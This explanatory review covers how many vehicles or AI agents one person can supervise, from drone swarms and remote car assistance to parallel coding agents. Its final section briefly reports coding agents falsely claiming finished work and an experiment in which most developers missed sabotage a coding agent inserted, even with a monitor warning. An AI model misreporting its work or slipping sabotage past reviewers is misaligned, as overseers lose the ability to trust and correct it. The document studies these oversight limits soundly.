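Gamers and professional pilots were significantly more confident than people with neither kind of experience, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend gamers as possible recruits, partly because gamers' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than the other groups' did in dangerous situations. This difference was not significant either. The study gives some reason to consider non-pilots, but little reason to prefer gamers among them. With only 15 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest advantage for pilots.

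The researchers also report that people were much more confident when they left the aircraft to its software than when they took over. This appears to be a mistake, because they added up the confidence ratings instead of averaging them, and the totals suggest about five automatic decisions for every two manual ones. If that ratio is right, confidence per decision was about equal in dangerous situations and slightly higher for manual decisions in safe ones.

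Gamers could not benefit from speed or from switching between units in this experiment, because they had only one aircraft and it waited for their answer. Other studies have found more of an advantage. In a 2009 study by McKinley and McIntire, described by Wheatcroft and colleagues, gamers controlled and landed simulated aircraft about as well as professional pilots, and both groups did better than people with neither background. *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload* (Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues, 2022) also found a link between gaming experience and how people coped with simulated search and rescue missions.

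A link between playing games and supervising vehicles well does not show that the games made people better operators. People with quick reactions and good attention may be more likely to take up games. A fairer test would assign people who rarely play to 30 hours of either a strategy game or another activity, then have both groups supervise several vehicles.

### What a strategy game leaves out

Even if speed transfers, people who issue commands faster don't necessarily supervise better. StarCraft players averaged 117 actions a minute, including some redundant clicks. The expert in the 1980s kept his helicopters busier than the best pair did while typing fewer commands. Constant action does little harm in a game where units wait for orders and an opponent is always active, but a supervisor who constantly changes the plans of vehicles that are doing well may make things worse.

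StarCraft units do what the player tells them and don't report a false position or lose their radio link, so a player can reach the top league without learning to diagnose a fault. Someone used to such units may trust a real vehicle's display too readily or give up on the vehicle after its first failure.

Players also get better feedback than operators. A player who sends too few tanks to a bridge sees them destroyed within moments and can try something else in the next match, but an operator who overlooks a suspicious car may never find out. Without that feedback, more hours of practice could make operators faster without improving their judgement.

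A better training simulation could make some vehicles fail without warning, include long periods when the right decision is to leave everything alone, and show trainees afterwards what they missed. Instructors could score trainees on how soon they notice a fault and whether they choose the right vehicle to help, as well as on how fast they give commands.

### Attention, spatial ability and selection

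Some differences between people remain after practice. In a review of how people work with software agents to control several robots, Chen and Barnes identify spatial ability, control of attention and gaming experience as important individual differences.

Spatial ability and attention control seem to affect different parts of the job. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had people manage four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software assistant that suggested new routes. Its suggestions were right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. People with better spatial ability found more targets and edited routes better. Self-reported attention control mattered more for the secondary tasks of answering messages and monitoring gauges. An employer who tested applicants only on commanding robots might therefore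 fail to identify those who would struggle when they also had to answer messages.

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied how much such differences matter when software does more of the work. Thirty people managed a convoy of one aircraft and two ground vehicles while watching for armed people and vehicles. They controlled the convoy by hand, with software that kept the vehicles the right distance apart, or with software that also proposed routes.

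Automation helped overall. People detected 55 percent of targets by hand and about 64 percent with either level of automation, and their workload ratings fell with each increase. But the best level depended on how well they did on a test of spatial orientation. People who did poorly found more targets with each increase in automation. Those who did well found the most with the middle level and lost some of that gain when the software also proposed routes.

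Spatial orientation also made a large difference to situation awareness when people worked by hand. People with high spatial orientation scores answered 84 percent of the awareness questions correctly, while those with low scores answered 57 percent correctly. With either level of automation, the low scorers did nearly as well as the high scorers.

The evidence for the other two traits was weaker. People who often played action games, which included shooters, racing games and strategy games, had better situation awareness. But this result was only just significant, and the researchers had tested several traits against several measures. Self-rated control of attention had no significant effect on reported workload, although people with better control had reported a lower workload in an earlier study by Chen and Barnes.

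An employer who wants to select for spatial ability also has to choose the right test. In the convoy experiment, performance was related to scores on a test in which people imagined themselves facing another direction. Scores on a test of comparing rotated cubes were not related to target detection or situation awareness. Each half of the group had only 15 people, so another experiment might give a different result.

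The US Air Force has adopted aptitude requirements and a training course for drone pilots with little or no flying experience. The convoy results suggest testing applicants for jobs supervising several vehicles with the software they would use, because the software may make up for much of a low score.

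## Swarms and commercial fleets

Most people in the experiments described so far supervised fewer than ten vehicles, and most of those vehicles were simulated. DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which began in 2017, put far more real vehicles under one person's command.

DARPA planned six field exercises at sites where US forces train for urban combat, and cancelled the fifth. One of the two main teams, led by Raytheon BBN, took up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground robots to the third exercise. By the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, its fleet had grown to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team had hoped for at least 250 vehicles.

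Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe that last exercise in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer the title's question with a plain yes. How much this means depends on how the work was divided among the commander, the rest of the team and the vehicles.

### Commanding from a virtual town

The vehicles were small and cheap. The ground robots cost about $3,600 each, and the four kinds of aircraft cost between $750 and $3,900. An aircraft's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so it had to return several times in a two-hour shift.

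The mission was to find and secure an important target in the town. Printed patterns, similar to QR codes, stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. When a vehicle's camera read a pattern, the matching icon appeared on the commander's display. Some enemies could disable a vehicle over Bluetooth until it reached a "medic". Printed patterns are much easier to recognise than real people or bombs. Adams and colleagues note that a system with more recognition errors might give the commander more work.

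The commander usually stood, in a room out of sight of the vehicles, and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the town as a model on a sand table, which the commander could turn, enlarge or move with two hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment and current task. A computer-generated voice announced when a play had failed.

The team called its plays "tactics". To search the outside of a building, the commander could point at it and choose Surveil. Software picked suitable aircraft nearby, and each one planned its own route. The commander could also name particular vehicles or a labelled group, which gave more control but took longer. When vehicles blocked one another, they first tried to find a way round. If they stayed stuck, the commander could order a Nudge, which made an aircraft climb and then plan again.

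Before each shift, the team also prepared a mission plan of many plays. The plan appeared above the model as a tree, with virtual switches that each released one part of it. These switches worked much like the Enable button in the 1980s helicopter simulation, but one press could start dozens of vehicles. On 16 November, a plan with only eight plays was meant to send out all 91 real vehicles available that day.

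### How hard the commanders worked

Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results show how well experts can use it but not how well a newly trained soldier would.

To estimate the commanders' workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and noise with a sound meter. Neural networks turned 30-second stretches of these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Together with a value for visual workload, these estimates gave an overall score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work. The researchers also asked the commanders to rate their own workload about every ten minutes.

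Of the 12,181 workload scores, 377 (about 3 percent) reached overload, and none fell low enough to count as too little work. Overload occurred on eight of the twelve shifts. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". Overload could be frequent and still account for about 3 percent of the scores because each spell was short.

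Four of the shifts show how weakly workload followed the number of vehicles:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Average estimated workload | Scores in overload | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 52 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 16 November | 91 real, 30 simulated | 50 | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17 November, noon | Up to 118 real and 125 simulated | 50 | 6.1% | 33 |
| 18 November, 1.30 p.m., two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 42 | 0% | 38 |

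The highest estimates came on a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles. The commander's own ratings for that shift were the lowest of the exercise. Either one of the measures was wrong for that hour or they measured different things, so the 3 percent figure is rough.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average value from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. If a commander was struggling to follow the display, the score would not have risen. On the other hand, stress speeds up the heart, and the algorithm sometimes seems to have counted stress as physical effort. The sound meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values in a plausible range.

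Still, on 16 November, about 16 percent of the scores were in overload during the first 35 minutes, when important visitors were watching, compared with 5 percent afterwards. The commander had rated stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the start. Normally the commander would have given the vehicles time to clear their own blockages, but with an audience watching, the commander stepped in early to keep the swarm moving.

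The longest period of overload, just over four minutes, came the next day during a network failure, when the commander was trying to restore the system and hardly any vehicles were moving. Anyone planning staffing by the number of vehicles in the air would have expected a low workload then.

### What "supervise" meant

Oregon State University quotes Adams as saying that the commanders "weren't physically driving each individual vehicle", which would be impossible with so many. Adams describes the job as choosing plays and making small adjustments to them.

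During the two-hour shift on 16 November, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them simulated. They were not all active at once, because aircraft kept returning for new batteries and enemies disabled many vehicles soon after launch. In the larger shift on 18 November, two commanders divided the area between them and sent out 110 different vehicles. One felt that sharing the job reduced the workload, but the other felt it added work because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

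The ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles covers only one job in a much larger crew. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger in the field, looked after the software that assigned vehicles, and told the commander what to do next. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled aircraft. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. That team's swarm commander planned the mission but did not command the vehicles directly, and "swarm operator" was a separate role.

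The commanders' accounts show that an operator can command 100 vehicles only while there is little need to think about individual ones. Both said that choosing vehicles one by one raised their workload. Some shifts mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the software would assign either kind to a play. When people were working in the launch area, a commander had to pick out the simulated aircraft by hand, because starting a real one by mistake could have injured someone. That commander described feeling "red lined".

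Later military projects have focused on making orders easier to give. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited companies to build an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that would turn a commander's ordinary language into orders for many vehicles. Commanders could then do without the menus and hand controllers used in OFFSET. The system would help less with the problems that overloaded OFFSET's commanders most, such as losing the network or not being sure which vehicles were safe to start.

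### Scheduling the operator's own work

OFFSET's software assigned tasks to vehicles. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant that also assigned tasks to the operator. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Copilot and used it to explore tunnels and caves in a DARPA competition.

The rules allowed only one person to communicate with the robots. That person had 30 minutes to prepare them and up to an hour to explore and report objects such as signs of survivors. Each robot needed a series of checks and commands before it could go in. At first, the operator followed a paper checklist while a colleague said what to do next. When the organisers cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, the team wanted software to take over the colleague's job.

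The first version of Copilot tracked the tasks and alerted the operator when each was due, so the operator no longer had to remember them. But it also added work, and the operator still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they had worked. The number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots, so the scrolling list, which showed only the next four, became hard to use.

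A mission with four robots involved about 60 tasks during setup and launch, or one every 30 seconds if they all fell within the half-hour of preparation. With 11 robots, the most the team used in its tests, there would be about 165 tasks, or one every 11 seconds. Better reminders alone could not have made that workload manageable.

The later version therefore did most of the routine tasks itself. It checked the conditions for each task, carried out the task, checked the result and tried again if the task failed. It drew up a new schedule about every 1.5 seconds. The operator still made the most important decisions, such as whether to send a robot into the cave. Copilot also showed each robot's tasks next to its health readings, so the operator could see both in one window.

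In one run of the final competition, all six robots entered the course within five and a half minutes. In an earlier round without Copilot, a single robot took longer than that on average. The team had also redesigned the whole display and gained another year of experience, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Copilot alone. The comparison measures only how fast the robots entered, and Kaufmann and colleagues left measuring the operator's workload for later research.

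The same redesign cut the time needed to check each report of a possible object from about 90 seconds to a target of 15. The team then lowered the confidence a robot needed before reporting something, using the time saved to let the operator check almost six times as many reports. This was reasonable, since the robots might otherwise have missed real objects, but it gave the operator no more free time.

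The team settled on six robots as the preferred number, although it thought the operator could handle more with the new interface. More than six would have overloaded the radio network when they came back into range and sent in their maps.

### Several cars in need of help at once

A driverless car usually needs a person only when it meets something it cannot or is not allowed to handle alone, such as road works. The person can then drive it remotely, or give it advice while the car steers and brakes. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of giving advice, with up to four cars requesting help at once.

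Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars past road works on a motorway. They clicked a series of waypoints, drew a path with the mouse, or chose from up to three paths the car suggested. They had two minutes to deal with all the cars' requests for guidance. The program could send up to seven requests at once, but early trials showed that four were very demanding.

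People missed more requests as the number rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw the paths. The amount of input required helps explain why. At the standard zoom, guiding one car past the road works took at least three choices from suggested paths, seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn paths. Four cars would therefore need at least 12 choices or 40 drawn paths in two minutes.

Workload ratings on a 20-point scale averaged 5.5 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The largest step was from one request to two, where people first had to decide which car to help and which to leave. People clearly preferred choosing from suggested paths, and they found it the least demanding method. (The abstract reports that it led to lower satisfaction, apparently because lower numbers on that scale meant higher satisfaction.)

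Suggested paths have an advantage only if the car can suggest a good one. Colley and colleagues assumed that the car could work out a path but lacked the permission or confidence to follow it. If a car is stuck because it has misunderstood the scene, all three suggestions may be wrong, and the operator may need a slower method. The simulation also had no radio delay. Every request concerned the same kind of road works, whereas a real operator would first have to find out what was wrong with each car.

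Remote operators can spend considerable time on a request besides driving. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists the steps experts described for remote driving. After receiving a request, the operator assesses the situation, takes over once the car is in a safe state, and chooses a control method, which the car must approve. The operator then drives past the difficulty, brings the car to a safe state again, hands back control, and keeps watching until the two disconnect. A company that timed only the driving would underestimate how long each request takes its staff.

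### More drones than a pilot can follow

Remote assistants can wait for requests, but pilots responsible for a fleet of drones also have to watch for trouble. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave pilots a mixed-reality headset, which shows virtual objects in the real room. Pilots saw a miniature city in front of them, with small models of the drones. They could watch all the drones, enlarge part of the city, change a drone's route or fly a drone by hand. While a pilot flew one drone, the others carried on by themselves.

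Six experienced pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. In each seven-minute session, the researchers paused the simulation three times and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. A score of 1 means all answers were right.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
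| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The pilots kept a fair idea of how the mission was going but lost track of individual drones, mostly as the fleet grew from five to ten. With 15 drones, several pilots stopped trying to improve the plan and stepped in only when something went wrong. One said that with a large fleet, the priority was "to keep everyone safe". Another repeatedly went through a mental checklist of coverage, batteries and alarms.

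Output per drone also fell with 15 drones, but this is weaker evidence that the pilots were overstretched. There were only 532 points to inspect, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each, even with a perfect pilot. They covered about 90 percent of the points, and the rest may have been hard to reach in time.

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones effectively with this system. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for actual flights, and one said he would fly 15 only in a simulator. The experiment had six pilots and did not compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it cannot show how much the miniature city helped. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, as they would in practice, so the pilots had more problems to handle as well as more drones to watch.

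If a pilot cannot watch every drone, warnings through another sense might help. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people wore a vibrating vest while monitoring a simulated car or drone. Up to three other vehicles rushed towards it, and the vest vibrated in places that showed where they were coming from. People had camera views alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or both.

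Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the cameras alone, and their workload did not rise. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car, perhaps because hazards could also come from above or below.

The vest may have helped because it gave the position of each hazard directly, not because it used touch. People with only the cameras had to find the hazards in four separate views. An arrow on the screen might have worked just as well. The awareness scores were self-ratings, so they may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

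Each person monitored only one vehicle at a time. With ten drones, a vibration on the left side would have to indicate which drone was in danger as well as where the danger was. If several drones were in danger at once, the operator might not be able to tell the signals apart.

### Rules and ratios

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, bar a pilot from flying more than one at once without a waiver. Companies that put on light shows with hundreds of drones rely on such waivers. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for drones flown beyond their operator's sight, which would make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, mainly responsible for safety. That suits a fleet better, because a fleet's safety depends on software, staffing and procedures as much as on one person's flying.

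Cruise, a driverless-car company then owned by General Motors, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo's cars may have needed help less often, and not every car in a fleet is on the road at the same time, so these figures do not show that Waymo's assistants were busier or its cars less safe.

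To judge a ratio, one also needs to know how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes:

share of time busy = vehicles per operator × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Cruise said that its cars were in contact with an assistant 2 to 4 percent of the time. At the low end of the published ranges, with 15 cars per assistant and 2 percent contact, an assistant would be busy 30 percent of the time. At the high end, with 20 cars and 4 percent, the figure would be 80 percent. Earlier studies found that performance suffered at 70 percent, which is well above the first figure but below the second.

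Even the same ratio and the same request rate can produce very different waits. Suppose that each car needs help once an hour, that a request takes 90 seconds on average, and that requests arrive at random. One company gives each operator 20 cars. Another has five operators who share 100 cars, so that whoever is free takes the next request. A standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| | One operator with 20 cars | Five operators sharing 100 cars |
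|---|---|---|
| Share of time busy | 50% | 50% |
| Average wait | 90 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Requests that wait more than 10 seconds | 47% | 10% |
| Requests that wait more than a minute | 36% | 2% |

Both companies could advertise one operator for every 20 cars. Sharing works better because a free operator can help while another is busy. If the cars needed help twice as often, the operators in both companies would have no spare time, and the queues would keep growing.

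Whether a wait is acceptable depends on where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. A car in a parking space can wait a minute for advice, but a car that is blocking an ambulance cannot. Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and others, who argue that it would be unsafe to rely on a remote person to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. On that view, remote help is suitable only for cars that are moving slowly or have already stopped somewhere safe. A company can therefore employ fewer operators if its cars can always reach a safe place by themselves, even if they need help just as often.

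Companies can also choose which vehicle gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, name Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots call on remote people when they are stuck or at risk. They studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots that learn from each intervention. To compare methods, they defined the return on human effort, which in simplified form is

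(supervisors / robots) × fleet's total reward / (1 + human time spent helping)

Their best method first helps robots that have stopped working, then those least certain what to do, then those most likely to fail. Early in training it leaves stopped robots alone, because showing a working robot what to do teaches the fleet more than restarting a broken one. In simulations with 100 robots, it achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods.

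This suggests that the order in which people help robots can matter a great deal, and that a fleet may need fewer supervisors as it learns. But the method assumes that all supervisors are equally good and that the only loss from an idle robot is the work it would have done. In a city, a stopped car can also block traffic behind it, so the company may have to restart it first even if nobody learns anything from doing so.

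### When everything goes wrong together

The queueing calculation assumes that the cars' problems are unrelated. But vehicles sometimes need help at the same time, even in normal operation. Imagine five cargo drones that each fly a 40-minute round trip by themselves, except for four minutes when the operator lands them by hand. The operator is busy only half the time, but if the drones' timing is random, at least two landings will overlap in 94 percent of rounds. Staggered departures would solve this on a calm day, though wind could still bring two drones in together.

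A failure that affects every vehicle is harder to plan for. Suppose the network fails and all 100 cars in the earlier example need help when it comes back. At 90 seconds each, five operators would need half an hour to help them all, and longer if cars that are moving again send ordinary requests. To help every car within two minutes, the company would need 100 operators, because nobody could finish a second request in that time.

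This would barely show in its records. The 100 cars would normally send 72,000 requests in a 30-day month, and one network failure would add 100, or about 0.14 percent. A manager who set staffing by the average would see no reason to change it.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Each request was easy to answer, but Waymo said afterwards that a surge in requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

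OFFSET's team had a worse version of the problem on 17 November. Every time it restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle and the software that assigned them. When the commander finally launched the mission, the display stopped showing where the vehicles were. Some of the older aircraft began to fall, probably because of the wind. Colleagues kept asking the commander to order the rest home, but the commander couldn't do so until the positions came back. A commander on another shift recalled "flying blind" because the positions were at least half a minute out of date.

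A company could keep extra staff on call, but few could afford enough to help every vehicle at once. When all the vehicles have the same problem, one decision might deal with many of them. An operator who has checked that a district's traffic lights are out could tell every car there to treat them as stop signs. The risk of a play for the whole fleet is that a mistake also reaches the whole fleet. For instance, the stop-sign instruction would be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

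Vehicles without a network connection cannot receive a group command, so each one also needs something safe to do on its own. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's robots kept exploring when they were out of radio range and sent in their maps when they returned. A car might pull over, and a drone might fly home. But if a hundred drones fly home together, they will all need the same landing area at once, and OFFSET's aircraft blocked one another in that area when many took off at the same time.

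## Supervising groups of software agents

A software developer can now run several AI agents at once, each working through its own list of instructions. One agent might fix a bug, write a test for the fix and update the documentation while another adds a feature. The agents use language models to write code, run commands, edit files and search the web. The developer starts each agent, works on something else, and comes back when the agent has finished or got stuck, much as the operators of the 1980s did with their helicopters.

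### Time alone and time in review

The measures from vehicle research apply to software agents with small changes. Neglect time is how long an agent works usefully alone. It ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask a question or starts to go wrong. Interaction time is how long the person spends instructing the agent and reviewing its work. Wait time now also includes the time the person takes to remember what the agent was asked to do and find out what it has done since.

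Suppose an agent can work alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review. The basic fan-out formula gives 40/10 + 1, or five agents. If the person also spends 10 minutes recovering context at each visit, the result falls to 40/20 + 1, or three. Unlike queueing time, context recovery takes up the person's own time, so adding it to the review time does not count any work twice.

Someone who wanted to stay below 70 percent utilization would stop at three agents without the context recovery and two with it.

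The same illustration shows what a queue of instructions can save. Suppose the 40 minutes consist of four tasks, each of which takes the agent 10 minutes and the person two and a half minutes to review:

| Tasks queued per visit | Time alone | Review + recovering context | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 minutes | 1.8 |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 10 + 10 = 20 minutes | 3 |
| 8 | 80 minutes | 20 + 10 = 30 minutes | 3.7 |

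A longer queue reduces the time spent recovering context, but each task still needs its own review, so fan-out stays below five at any queue length. The helicopter operators did not have this review burden, since a piece of cargo was either at home base or not.

A queue also lets mistakes spread. If the agent's bug fix is wrong, its next two tasks may produce a test that accepts the wrong behaviour and documentation that describes it.

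New instructions should usually go at the end of the queue. *Switch-SWE (2026)* tested seven coding agents that had to leave a task unfinished, work on another and then return to the first. All seven completed fewer of the original tasks and cost more to run than when they worked without interruption. When an operator pressed Interrupt, a helicopter kept the rest of its command list, but a software agent can apparently lose track of what it was doing.

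Few agents have worked alone for close to 40 minutes. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the median turn, or uninterrupted stretch of work, lasted 45 seconds. Only the longest 0.1 percent of turns exceeded 45 minutes, though that threshold had been under 25 minutes three months earlier. Agents have improved since the study. The title of *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave (2026)* refers to the awkwardness of short waits. A person who turns to a second agent for 45 seconds may spend most of that time working out what it is doing.

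### How many agents people run

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight agents, except for one person who had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

All 14 interviewees found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer without anyone noticing. One person could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not change the same files. Another interviewee had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

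The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes figures that OpenAI published in November, in which more than two thirds of the company's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. The researchers were not necessarily instructing all of these agents themselves. The counts in an earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), included subagents, which other agents start. If the November figures do too, some of those researchers may have been dealing with a single agent that managed the rest.

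OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so choosing tasks better may explain part of the improvement.

At a 46 percent success rate, someone who gives each of four agents a two-to-four-hour task should expect about two to succeed unaided. If the outcomes are independent, all four will succeed less than 5 percent of the time. The person does not know in advance which agents will succeed, so all four need checking. Two to four hours is how long a person would take to do each task. An agent may need much less, so these figures are not neglect times.

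Individual jobs can also differ greatly from the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing inference code, which runs a finished model. A supervisor with one agent on each job should check on them at very different intervals.

### Plans, summaries and a dashboard

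Long and colleagues also built ParallelPilot, a program to help people supervise parallel agents. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same file. A log summarises what each agent has done, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or need an answer.

Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had up to 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with it, and up to 20 minutes to complete another six with ordinary tools. The last four rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

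| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. People were much better at noticing that an agent needed help, but not reliably better at fixing the problem. Long and colleagues suggest that a summary can show that an agent has stopped without giving the detail a person needs to judge its approach. Some participants had also kept track of the work by switching between sessions and working out what each agent was doing. They did this less with ParallelPilot, and one described "giving up my internal representation".

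Participants did not have to review the code or merge the agents' changes, which may be the longest part of the job. The researchers checked that the changes existed, not that a careful reviewer would have accepted them. The extra agent at peak is therefore evidence that the program makes coordination easier, but little can be inferred from it about how many agents someone could run while also reviewing all their work. The developers used all the features together, so it is also unclear whether the plan, the log or the dashboard helped most.

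### Errors inside plausible work

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI (2026)* points out that Sheridan developed his account of supervisory control for physical systems with clear ground truth. If a helicopter flies to the wrong place, the supervisor can see that on the map. A software agent's mistake can be harder to spot, because its report can have the right format, cite real web pages and still contain a wrong number.

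In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed how easily people miss such errors. Twelve employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each person had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes from a website, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

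People and agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong, including ten of the twelve aquarium calculations. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time, so the study does not show how many errors people would have caught if they had given one agent their full attention.

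The researchers then tested three ways of summarising finished work. Another group of twelve, most of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Type of summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Average time per answer, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
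| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised those steps. The checklist drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Each type of summary came with different questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

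In a third study, people used a new interface based on these results. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A designer who measured only interaction time would consider the new interface an improvement, because shorter reviews raise fan-out.

Deliberate sabotage can be even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring program displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

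### Reviewing can take longer than the work

Reading everything an agent produces is rarely practical. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, one minute of an agent's writing would take three and a half to ten minutes to read. Agents also spend time running tests and looking through files, which gives the reader a chance to catch up, but a person reading every line could still fall behind a single busy agent.

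*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Around 40 percent said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

The survey also shows that supervising agents can be demanding even when they reduce the overall workload. Of the respondents, 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both. The agents may have taken over typing and routine searching, leaving people with a higher proportion of difficult judgements. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative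 sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

The number of agents a person can supervise depends on how much of the agents' work can safely go unread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* describes two systems whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's. Someone with time for 30 reviews a day could supervise about 77 tasks with the first system and 101 with the second. The second system presumably made it easier to tell which answers needed checking.

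### Approving and interrupting

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which is a form of management by consent. In the Anthropic study, people relied on this less as they gained experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

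Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy. In vehicle terms, people seem to move from management by consent towards management by exception. That would make sense with several agents, because a person can't approve every step of one while reviewing another.

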